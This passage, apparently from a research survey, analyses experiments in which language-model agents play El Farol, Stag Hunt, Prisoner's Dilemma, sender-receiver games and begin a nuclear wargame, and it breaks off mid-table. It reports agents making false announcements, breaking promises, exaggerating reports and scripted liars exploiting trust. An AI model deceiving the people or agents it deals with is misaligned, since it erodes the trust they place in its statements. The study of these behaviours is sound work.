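El Farol is better evidence of how well the models interpreted one another. With five players, going to the bar earns 10 if at most two players go. Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed home. A lone Claude or GPT agent among four Llama agents would expect a crowd and stay home if it believed their announcements, but would go if it recognised them as false.

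Claude averaged 7.40 among Llama agents when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, so it must have gone in during roughly three quarters of the rounds or more. It gave the Llama agents trust scores between 1.0 and 1.6, which is consistent with expecting their announcements to be false. GPT averaged only 1.30 and 3.30 in the same positions over the whole game. Its trust scores for Llama started higher, at about 2, and fell to about 1 in the second half, so it may have taken longer to discount the announcements.

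The paper's measure of announcement compliance reverses this comparison. Claude went in 74% and 86% of the cases where Llama announced "go", which the measure counts as compliance, but Claude succeeded by expecting Llama to do the opposite of what it announced. GPT scored only 14% and 33% because it usually stayed home, which is what an agent would do if it believed the announcements.

The Llama agents lost almost nothing by being in these groups, because they also earned close to 0 in their own groups. A large payoff gap therefore does not always mean that one model has exploited another.

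### Why trust rose between Claude and GPT

Shi and colleagues report that in Diner's Dilemma groups that mixed Claude and GPT, trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although the agents kept ordering expensive meals. In the first round, the agents broke about 90% of their promises to order cheap meals. By the fourth, they were truthfully announcing that they would order expensive ones.

The increase makes sense because agents earn high trust scores for doing what they announce, even when they announce a defection. The agents could now predict one another better, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

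The change was less complete than this account suggests. If every announcement from the fourth round on had been true, at most 30% of the announcements in the whole game could have been false. The results for groups with four Claude agents fit this limit, but in groups with four GPT agents and one Claude agent, the GPT agents failed to do what they announced at least 66% of the time. When Claude announced first in these groups, its average trust in the GPT agents rose only from 1.3 in the first five rounds to 2.2 in the last five.

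Llama agents playing with copies of themselves gave one another an average score of 1.07, though nearly all of them ordered the cheap option. They had announced the opposite, so they deserved low scores for following through. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it gave them an average score of 2.1 in the first half of the game and 3.3 in the second, while earning almost nothing itself.

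## Trust after a false message, and what restores it

Agents in Shi and colleagues' games gave low trust scores to partners that broke their word, but an agent that gives a low score may then stop relying on the partner, give it another chance, or recognise the lie and carry on as before. Researchers have tested how agents respond by adding liars to a game in which promises had worked almost perfectly.

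### One word among four hunters

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, by Madmoun and Lahlou, uses the four-player Stag Hunt described earlier, in which hunting stag earns 10 only if all four players do it and hunting hare always earns 3. Each mixed group contained Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and played three rounds. The cooperation rate rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In groups of two same-family pairs, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds.

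This game favours promises, because a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. The prompts may also have helped, since the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in whether agents could send messages. Agents who could send messages were told that their goal was to send a word that would help them coordinate, while those who couldn't were told to analyse "the risk of coordination failure".

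The paper also reports "identical patterns" for GPT-4o and o1-preview, but it tested them in a different game. Four players contributed tokens to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by four and divided equally. Each token therefore returned one token to its contributor, so an agent lost nothing by keeping its promise even if the others broke theirs.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave agents different personalities and found that natural-language messages visibly reduced cooperation in a single-round Stag Hunt.

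### When one hunter always lies

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) extended the four-player game to five rounds, using the same models. They replaced some agents with scripts that always broadcast "stag" and, in the main test, always hunted hare. They called these agents "Byzantine", a computing term for components that may behave maliciously. The 720 trials covered six models in three line-ups.

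The table shows how often the language-model agents in the first line-up hunted stag. Each row covers 20 trials, and in these conditions every agent could see all earlier messages, choices and payoffs.

| Scripted agents in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
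| Two, always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Without a liar, all four agents hunted stag together in only 77% of rounds. When one agent always lied, the stag hunt could never succeed, and every agent that hunted stag earned 0 instead of 3.

El Mir and colleagues report that agents detected the betrayal within one round, yet about 50% continued to cooperate. That figure includes the first round, before any agent had seen a lie. From round 2 onwards, cooperation averaged about 38%.

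Some of this persistence is defensible. Suppose an agent starts out treating every rate at which a partner might keep its word as equally likely. After *n* broken promises and no kept ones, it should put the chance that the partner keeps the next one at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 33% after one broken promise, 25% after two and 17% after four. The agent needs at least a 30% chance that all three partners will hunt stag, so after one broken promise it can justify another attempt if it is sure of the other two partners. After a second, it should hunt hare from round 3 onwards.

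The average combines models that behaved very differently. After the first lie, Mixtral hunted hare for the rest of the game in all 13 of its trials, and DeepSeek did so in all 19. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round on average, almost exactly what an agent would earn by trusting the liar once and never again (2.40). Qwen and Llama earned 0.45, which means they hunted hare in 15% of rounds.

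### Noticing a lie and acting on it

In round 2 of one trial, Mixtral wrote in its reasoning that Agent 2 had said "stag" but hunted hare. It predicted that Agent 2 would do so again, so it chose hare.

In the fifth round of another trial, Qwen wrote that Agent 1 had consistently hunted hare despite similar signals. It then suggested that the repeated cooperative words might indicate "a growing trust among the players" and hunted stag. Showing Qwen the record again would probably not have helped, because it had already identified the false messages and still predicted cooperation from the same words.

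One example cannot show that this was the usual reason. The researchers searched 14,400 pieces of reasoning and found references to betrayal in 88–92% of those from Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 16–21% of those from Qwen and Llama. These figures cover all the experiments, including those without a liar, so they don't measure how often an agent noticed a particular lie, but they are consistent with Qwen and Llama often overlooking the lies.

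### When the liar sometimes tells the truth

The same persistence could have earned the agents more points against the agent that hunted hare only half the time. If all three language-model agents had kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded in half the rounds and averaged 5 points each. Instead they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have earned by always hunting hare.

An agent could get the higher payoff only if all three of its partners also hunted stag. Once the two honest partners were each only 62% likely to do so, and the unreliable one 50% likely, the chance that all three would hunt stag was 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 19%, which made hare the better choice. Stag was worthwhile only if each honest partner was at least 77% likely to hunt it. An agent could therefore judge the unreliable partner correctly and still have to choose hare because the honest partners had lost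 confidence.

El Mir and colleagues report that the unreliable agent earned an average of 2.64, 11% more than the others. But it too would have earned 3 by always hunting hare, so its false promises did not make it better off than playing safe.

### Telling agents who can hear whom

In another set of trials without liars, El Mir and colleagues limited whose words each agent could see. In a *ring*, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a *star*, a central agent saw everyone's words, while the others saw only the central agent's. Only some prompts mentioned these limits. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

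| Visible words | Prompt disclosed who could see what | Prompt did not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Mostly the central agent's (star) | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents knew messages were hidden, not because they lost the information in them, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The disclosing prompt included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt omitted the number of players and the earlier choices of players whose words the agent could not see.

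These changes had some effect, since the rates differed even when everyone's words were visible. But they probably don't explain the whole collapse. Based on the paper's appendix, all the disclosing prompts appear to include the question about safety, yet cooperation fell from 70% to 5% when some words were hidden.

The high scores in the right-hand column do not show better interpretation either. An agent in the ring saw two promises and had no reason to suspect that a third partner existed. It succeeded because that partner happened to cooperate. An agent that knew about the silent partner had more reason for caution, although caution lowered scores in these groups.

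El Mir and colleagues also argue that liars and restricted communication make each other's effects worse. In a star network with no liar, agents hunted stag 24% of the time. When the central agent lied, the other agents did so 13% of the time, compared with 28% when the liar was elsewhere in the star. A liar therefore clearly did further damage only in the central position.

### An early model that did not forgive

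In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite behaviour in GPT-4. When it played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a script that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Reordering or renaming the options made no difference, nor did describing the payoffs as dollars or coins instead of points.

GPT-4 may have understood its partner. A selfish player should defect against a partner that cooperates whatever happens, especially when it knows the game will end after ten rounds. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it as much as possible.

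When told instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3, which resembles generous tit-for-tat. The statement gave GPT-4 a reason to see the defection as accidental, but it may have prompted a kinder answer without changing how GPT-4 interpreted the defection.

Other early studies also found that trust was hard to recover. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT-4 agents rarely resumed cooperation after both had defected, whether the prompt described them as selfish or fair. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were generally more inclined to cooperate than people, but under unfavourable conditions they began with trust and then mostly defected. The paper compares this to *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

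Later results are less uniform. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models retaliated but were also generous, and they responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

### Apologies in newer models

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested forgiveness more recently. The table shows what happened when one copy of a model exploited another in a Prisoner's Dilemma and then apologised, with no option to pay compensation.

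| Model | Exploiter cooperated next | Exploited partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini's apologies were almost perfectly reliable, yet more than half of the agents that received them defected. Those agents may have believed the apologies and defected anyway, but the result shows that a model can send reliable reassurances and still not cooperate when it receives them.

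In the separate experiment that allowed compensation, Mistral agents whose partners had exploited them defected next in 59 of 60 cases, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. GPT-4's refusal to forgive therefore does not generalize to every newer model.

An apology can also predict more cooperation from one model and less from another. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it did not. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it did not. A receiver that applied Claude's pattern to Mistral would expect more cooperation after an apology when it should expect less.

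Some messages were misleading because the sender confused the options. Option A meant defection, but Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended that both players choose it as a way to cooperate. In one case, Claude proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA" and then defected, as did its partner. A receiver would have predicted Claude's move correctly by relying on the option it named rather than on the word "cooperating".

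### Game, model or prompt

The payoffs explain part of the contrast between GPT-4 and Qwen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 gained by refusing to forgive a partner that had become harmless. In the Stag Hunt, Qwen lost points each time it trusted a partner that never cooperated. GPT-4's choice could be consistent with an accurate belief about its partner, but Qwen's is hard to justify after its partner had lied several times.

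Mixtral and Qwen behaved very differently in the same game, as did GPT-5.5 and Mistral. These differences come from the models, not the payoffs, although El Mir and colleagues could not determine whether training, size or something else was responsible.

These tendencies can also change with the group and the prompt. GPT-4o switched permanently to hare in all 27 of its trials in four-player groups, sometimes hunting hare before anyone had lied. In five- and six-player groups, it switched permanently in only 10 of 27 trials. The larger groups also included different models, so either group size or membership could explain the difference. A single sentence about mistakes changed GPT-4's behaviour. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, two agents whose prompts described them as fair cooperated almost all the time, but the cooperation rate fell below 20% when a fair agent faced a selfish one.

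A developer therefore cannot assume that forgiveness measured with one game and prompt will be the same with another. Many of the models El Mir and colleagues tested are also well behind those in use in 2026, so the exact rates they found are a poor guide to current systems.

### Making cooperation pay

Designers can change what an agent gains by cooperating instead of relying on better interpretation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms for doing this across four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash in every combination, and told each agent to maximise its own points.

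Under *repetition*, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent behaviour. Under *mediation*, agents could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. Under *contracts*, they could agree to enforced payments that depended on their actions. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators' plans and the contracts.

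A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 0.32 | Not calculated |
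| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition and reputation should each have been enough to sustain cooperation. The study's Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a lone defector. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation throughout therefore earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points. Defecting from the start against a partner that never forgives earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average, for a total of 7. The same calculation applies when partners change, if each new partner punishes past defectors.

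Changing partners almost halved the score. The agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

A past defection can be hard to interpret because it may have been a justified response to someone else's. Tewolde and colleagues supplied the records of earlier partners, which could help an agent judge whether a defection was justified, but the score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Given the reported margins of about 0.14 and 0.10, that drop is too small to show that the extra information did harm. It is also uncertain whether contracts really scored higher than mediation.

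Contracts work by making a partner's intentions less important. Suppose two players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator *x* points. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − *x*. If the partner defects, cooperating earns *x* and defecting earns 1. When *x* is greater than 1, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so neither player needs to believe the other's promise.

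An agent can still agree to a poor contract or handle one badly. Claude averaged 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14. Gemini's score could exceed 1 because payments sometimes left it with more than its share of the gains from cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

The scores in the last column are near-perfect because models that earned less became rarer during that simulation; the individual models did not change or learn to trust. An open marketplace where weaker models remain common may look more like the middle column.

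### Penalties and enforcement

Tewolde and colleagues do not directly test a penalty for a broken announcement with any of their mechanisms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a board game in which players need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Reaching it earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip. In one version, a player promises to give its partner chips for later moves but can refuse when the time comes. In another, the game transfers the promised chip automatically, and a player that does not have it scores 0 for the whole game.

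The best joint result gives each player 70 points, so a player missing one chip worth 5 could lose everything. The penalty gives players a strong incentive to keep enough chips, but it punishes inability as harshly as bad faith. Wyse and colleagues report that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. They do not isolate the penalty's effect, because the contract also enforces transfers and gives players time to negotiate beforehand.

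The natural-language contracts keep the negotiation as a transcript instead of turning it into code. Before each move, another language model reads the transcript and decides whether the agreement covers that move. Players no longer have to decide whether a partner's promise is sincere, but they now depend on this model to interpret it correctly.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* also let players punish one another in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else. Adding messages increased contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. According to the paper, payoffs fell because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

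This comparison is doubtful because the groups with messages may have played six rounds instead of ten. The paper reports that, with a multiplier of 4, these groups contributed everything and earned 480 each. Under the stated rules, that is exactly the total for six rounds without punishment, while ten rounds would have earned them 800. If they also played only six rounds at the lower multiplier, they earned about 21 tokens per round, compared with 18 for the ten-round groups without messages. Their lower total would then not be evidence that talk had backfired.

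*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) discusses deposits, insurance and automatic refunds as ways to allocate losses when a commitment fails, but leaves their design to future work. For example, a refund could depend on comparing an agent's payment instructions with the payment service's statements. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and set aside enough money to cover it.

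## Experiments that change only the message

Madmoun and Lahlou's hunters cooperated far more often once each could broadcast a word. This increase does not show that the agents understood one another, because an agent that ignored every incoming word could still play differently when talking is allowed. The prompt now includes instructions about messages, and each agent writes a message of its own, which it may then stick to. Early cooperation also gives later rounds a friendlier history.

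Replaying a decision from a finished game and changing only the message removes most of these differences, because the rules and history stay the same.

### Steadier play in games with talk

Lorè and colleagues made both kinds of comparison with four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each model played against a copy of itself. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they used *Snowdrift*, where the best reply is to do the opposite of the partner, and *Harmony*, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. The prompts presented each game in six ways: neutrally, or as a matter of business, environmental policy, friendship, teamwork or international relations. The researchers ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and framing, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs playing ten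 rounds each.

On average, agents switched from their previous choice 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five. The table shows these counts for each model, out of 24 combinations.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Steadier | Less steady |
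|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.4% | 11.3% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite | 91.7% | 18.2% | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13 | 3 |
| Falcon | 37.0% | 28.6% | 10 | 2 |

Qwen and Granite account for about 87% of the average reduction. All five reversals came from Gemma and Falcon in the friendship and teamwork framings.

An agent can play steadily without interpreting messages correctly. One that defects in every round, whatever an honest partner tells it, scores higher for steadiness than one that correctly changes its move when its partner's plans change. The messages also gave the agents little to interpret, because the prompt told them not to disclose their actions or strategy. They could express an attitude but were not supposed to announce a move, so nobody can check their messages against their actions as Shi and colleagues did.

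The problem is clearest in Harmony, where cooperating earns 5 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 0 against a defector, so no belief about the partner should change an agent's choice in a round. Yet Qwen's switching fell from 99.8% to 9.3%. The messages improved Qwen's play, but not by supplying information it needed about its partner's plans.

Play became more cooperative as well as steadier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate rose from 59% to 82% and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round. In the Stag Hunt, the average payoff rose from 3.38 to 4.37.

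### A habit of alternating

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched moves at all nine opportunities. An agent that chooses at random, with the same odds in every round, switches at most half the time. In Harmony, both Qwen agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 pairs, and in 434 of those they made the same move in every round. Each agent in these 434 pairs earned 5 points in one round and nothing in the next, when it could have earned 5 every time. Retaliation cannot explain this, because two tit-for-tat players that make the same move will keep making it.

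The prompt may be part of the explanation. The options were always called A and B and always appeared in the same order. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter would produce this pattern, and that they did not vary the presentation to test for it. The last thing an agent wrote before each choice was a letter in games without messages, but a sentence in games with them. Writing any sentence might be enough to remove that tendency, whatever the partner wrote back.

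An earlier experiment by Lore and Heydari suggests that the habit does not come from random sampling. They used the same models and framings, but only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve over ten rounds. When they set the models to always choose the most probable output, Qwen and Granite scored 0.5236 in 11 of their 12 framings without messages. This is almost exactly the score of a population that alternates from round to round between all cooperating and all defecting. With messages, the score fell to 0 in nine of those 11 framings.

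This measure misses switching when half the agents alternate out of step with the other half, because the average stays flat and play looks stable. The later experiment avoided this problem by counting each agent's own switches.

### Replaying the same decision

For the replays, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and presented each one again with seven versions of the current message. They recorded the probability that the model would choose A. If this probability is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, then

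chance of switching = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

An agent that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds will switch 18% of the time. An undecided agent, with a probability of 0.5 in both rounds, will switch 50% of the time. An agent whose preference has moved, so that the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, will switch 82% of the time.

The irrelevant text in these tests was statements such as "The sky is blue." The table shows how much each version lowered the chance of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative figure means the agent became more likely to switch.

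| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text, no label | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
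| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Only Qwen became clearly steadier after its partner's message than after unlabelled irrelevant text. Irrelevant text steadied Falcon about as much as the partner's message did. The partner's message had almost no effect on Gemma or Granite, so the latest message cannot explain why Granite switched so much less in the full games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages, the agent's own words or the accumulated history may have been responsible.

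Both the content of a message and its stated source mattered in Qwen. The partner's message had about three times the effect when the prompt attributed it to the partner rather than to Qwen itself. Irrelevant text had the opposite effect when the prompt attributed it to the partner. This is some evidence that Qwen treats a partner's words differently from other text.

But Qwen's own words, labelled as the partner's, worked as well as the real message. Qwen may need only a suitable sentence attributed to its partner, rather than the information in the partner's actual message. We can't tell from this comparison, because the partner was a copy of Qwen playing the same game, so the two messages may often have been nearly identical. A clearer test would replace the partner's message with one that expressed the opposite intention.

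The results also show that text can affect a choice without providing relevant information. Irrelevant text made Qwen steadier almost entirely by making it favor one option more strongly within each round (6.4 of the 7.4 points). The partner's message did this too, but about a third of its effect came from reducing how much Qwen's preference shifted between rounds.

### The partner's last move

A second set of replays varied both the partner's previous action and its message. The partner had just chosen either A, the cooperative action, or B. It then sent one of two sentences, saying it meant to pursue either "the mutually beneficial outcome" or its "own highest possible score". The agent's own previous action was always A.

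The table shows how much more often each model would switch after the selfish sentence than after the cooperative one, in percentage points.

| Model | Partner had just cooperated | Partner had just defected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | 39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | 19.9 | −12.7 |

After cooperation, the selfish sentence made all four models less steady than the cooperative one did. After defection, it made them steadier, though barely in Falcon. One interpretation is that a message makes an agent less steady when it conflicts with what the partner has just done. Considering a message alongside the partner's actions is part of reading a signal well. Gemma's result also shows that an average can be misleading, since its partner's real messages had almost no effect on average but these sentences had large effects in opposite directions.

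These figures still measure steadiness, not whether the agent moved towards the better choice. In the Stag Hunt, an agent should usually play safe when its partner has just defected and now declares selfish aims, but an agent that kept cooperating would also count as steady.

### Removing a trace of the message

Lorè and colleagues then looked inside Qwen and Falcon while the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both models process text in 28 layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every piece of text. The researchers averaged these numbers after cooperative sentences and after selfish ones. The difference between the two averages is a *direction*, a pattern of numbers that separates the two kinds of message. Both averages included equal numbers of cooperating and defecting partners, so the partner's last move could not produce the difference.

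From about layer 18, adding this pattern pushed both models towards A more strongly than adding a random pattern of the same size. The researchers then started new games and removed the pattern each time an agent chose an action. Removing it at layer 18 or earlier did not significantly increase switching, but removing it at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen's confidence in each choice stayed high, so it had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random.

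For this last step, the researchers did not run matching games with a different pattern removed as a control, so general damage to the late layers might have had a similar effect. The cooperative and selfish sentences also favour different actions, so the pattern may represent the choice the model is about to make rather than its interpretation of what its partner meant.

### Wording, framing and language

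Because surrounding text can affect a choice so much, the effect of a message may depend on how the rest of the prompt is worded. Lore and Heydari tested this by rewording their prompt. Messages made play significantly smoother in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing with the original prompt, in 15 after light rewording, and in 12 after heavier rewording. Granite improved in all six framings with all three versions of the prompt.

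The exceptions were much less consistent. When the models always chose their most probable output, Gemma's play in the friendship framing was perfectly smooth without messages, but messages disrupted it. Lore and Heydari suggest that the friendly setting conflicts with payoffs that reward defection. With the same prompt and ordinary sampling, messages made Gemma's play smoother in that framing. After the heavier rewording, messages made its play less smooth in the teamwork framing instead.

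Lore and Heydari also placed 50 agents in networks, where each agent sent one message to all its neighbours. Full sentences either helped or made no clear difference. In random networks, Qwen and Gemma were slightly less stable with one-word messages than with no messages, although single words had helped both models in pairs. The researchers suspect that one word gives a group too little context to agree on its meaning.

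Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) compared games with and without talk in English, Arabic and Vietnamese in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*. They told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, without revealing its partner's personality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talk improved Llama 4 Maverick's results in Arabic and in most of the English games, but worsened them in Vietnamese. Talk made GPT-4o's results slightly worse in all three languages. The paper's conclusion that talk fosters cooperation in this game fits only some of its results.

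They also tested Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching fairly often. With messages, they improved only slightly. Both agents could argue for their own preferred choice, which may have cancelled out the benefit of talking, as it seems to have done in the 1989 experiment with people.

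The uncertainty around these averages is large. The researchers also translated the whole prompt, including the rules and the personalities, so the differences between languages may have nothing to do with how the agents interpreted messages.

### Messages made of numbers

Agents might also signal in ways that a human observer would not recognise. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, GPT-4o agents had to communicate by sending ten numbers with no agreed meaning. In a second condition, agents produced ten numbers without being asked to communicate, and in a third, a program supplied random numbers. All three conditions therefore included numbers but differed in where the numbers came from.

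The researchers measured how varied the numbers were on a scale from 0 (the same number every time) to 1 (all numbers equally common). In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the score was 0.39 for numbers meant as messages, 0.96 for the agents' other numbers and 0.98 for the program's numbers. They treat the low score for messages as a sign of structured signalling.

In repeated games of Harmony, 83% of the numbers meant as messages were 5, which is also the payoff for mutual cooperation. If a sender nearly always sends 5, its partner learns almost nothing about the sender's next move. To show that the agents were communicating, the researchers would have to find that senders used different numbers before cooperating than before defecting, and that the numbers affected receivers, which Lowe and colleagues call positive listening.

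The agents' behaviour provides only weak support. The researchers compared how cooperation changed over ten rounds in each condition with how it changed when agents could talk in English. The correlation was 0.49 when the messages were ordinary numbers, 0.44 when there were no messages, and only 0.38 when the messages were numbers in hexadecimal, which also uses the letters A to F.

Talking in English did not have a consistent effect either. It reduced cooperation in the single-round Stag Hunt mentioned earlier, but increased cooperation in the final round of a repeated Stag Hunt between a cooperative agent and a selfish one.

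### Language models as senders and receivers

Unlike these experiments, sender–receiver games have a true state against which researchers can check both the message and the response. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the biased sender in Crawford and Sobel's game.

The models nearly always reported the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.08, for example, a sender that saw 0.40 would report 0.48. Whether the prompt stressed honesty or the sender's own payoff made almost no difference. Some of Cai and Wang's human senders used the same strategy.

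A receiver that knows the bias can recover the state from these exaggerated reports by subtracting the bias. The payoffs imply that even a receiver that takes the reports at face value would do better with these senders than in the most informative equilibrium. The table shows the receiver's average squared error if every report is exactly the state plus the bias.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Taking the report literally | Subtracting the bias |
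|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0 |

The study's receiver was a statistical program that learned from examples how messages corresponded to true states, so the study does not show which of these a language model would do.

A receiver that misreads the format of messages can make an informative sender look uninformative, and that program did so in one condition. The researchers had told the senders how many intervals the equilibrium allows, and GPT-5.5 gave the correct seven intervals in 80% of its messages at a bias of 0.01. But the program read the first number in every message as a point on a single scale, so "Interval 7" became 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 became 0.51. It scored the messages at 0.17, where 1 means full information. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected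 the error, the score was 0.54, close to the theoretical value of 0.53.

Other experiments do use language models as receivers. *Verification Required* (2026) reports a tournament in which models that were good senders tended to be poor receivers, and vice versa. In a closer test of one pair, the receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic as the sender's claims became less credible. This was the right direction of adjustment, though not necessarily the right amount. A disclosure rule largely stopped the sender from inventing facts, but the sender began leaving out unfavourable ones instead, so the receiver had to judge what missing information meant.

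*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in the main experiment. Because these two models were selected for agreeing with the theory, we can't infer from their later behaviour how language models in general interpret signals.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains receivers to imitate people who react too weakly to evidence. The receivers calculate a belief explicitly before they act. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, and a piece of evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. By Bayes' rule, the chance of guilt is 80%. One simulated receiver raises the ratio of 4 to the power 0.304, which reduces it to about 1.52 and the chance of guilt to about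 60%. The explicit calculation makes the belief easy to measure, but the researchers prescribed the error, so it does not show how an untrained model would respond.

There is less evidence on signals that take money or effort to send. Besides the compensation payments that Ufeoshi and colleagues studied, the closest work concerns human job applicants. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models a labour market in which a carefully written application takes effort and, on average, indicates greater ability. Language models let anyone write such an application with little effort. In the paper's simulation of the market without this signal, hiring depended much less on ability. Employers in the simulation could not recover the lost information by reading more carefully, because weak applicants could send the same letter as strong ones.

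## Simulated crises between states

A government that sees troops gathering near its border must judge whether its rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Researchers put language models in this position with *wargames*, in which each model leads a state and chooses among actions from diplomatic protest to nuclear attack. The models issue and read non-binding public statements and see actions that could have several motives.

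In *Shall we play a game?*, the strategy scholar Payne (2026) describes a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

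### How a turn worked

In every turn, each model wrote a reflection on the crisis, including how far it trusted its opponent, and then forecast the opponent's next action. It then publicly signaled its intended action and privately chose its actual one. The signal could include a conditional threat.

The models chose their actions from a 30-step *escalation ladder*. Each step had a value, but the models saw only the descriptions.

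| Value | What the steps involve |
|---|---|
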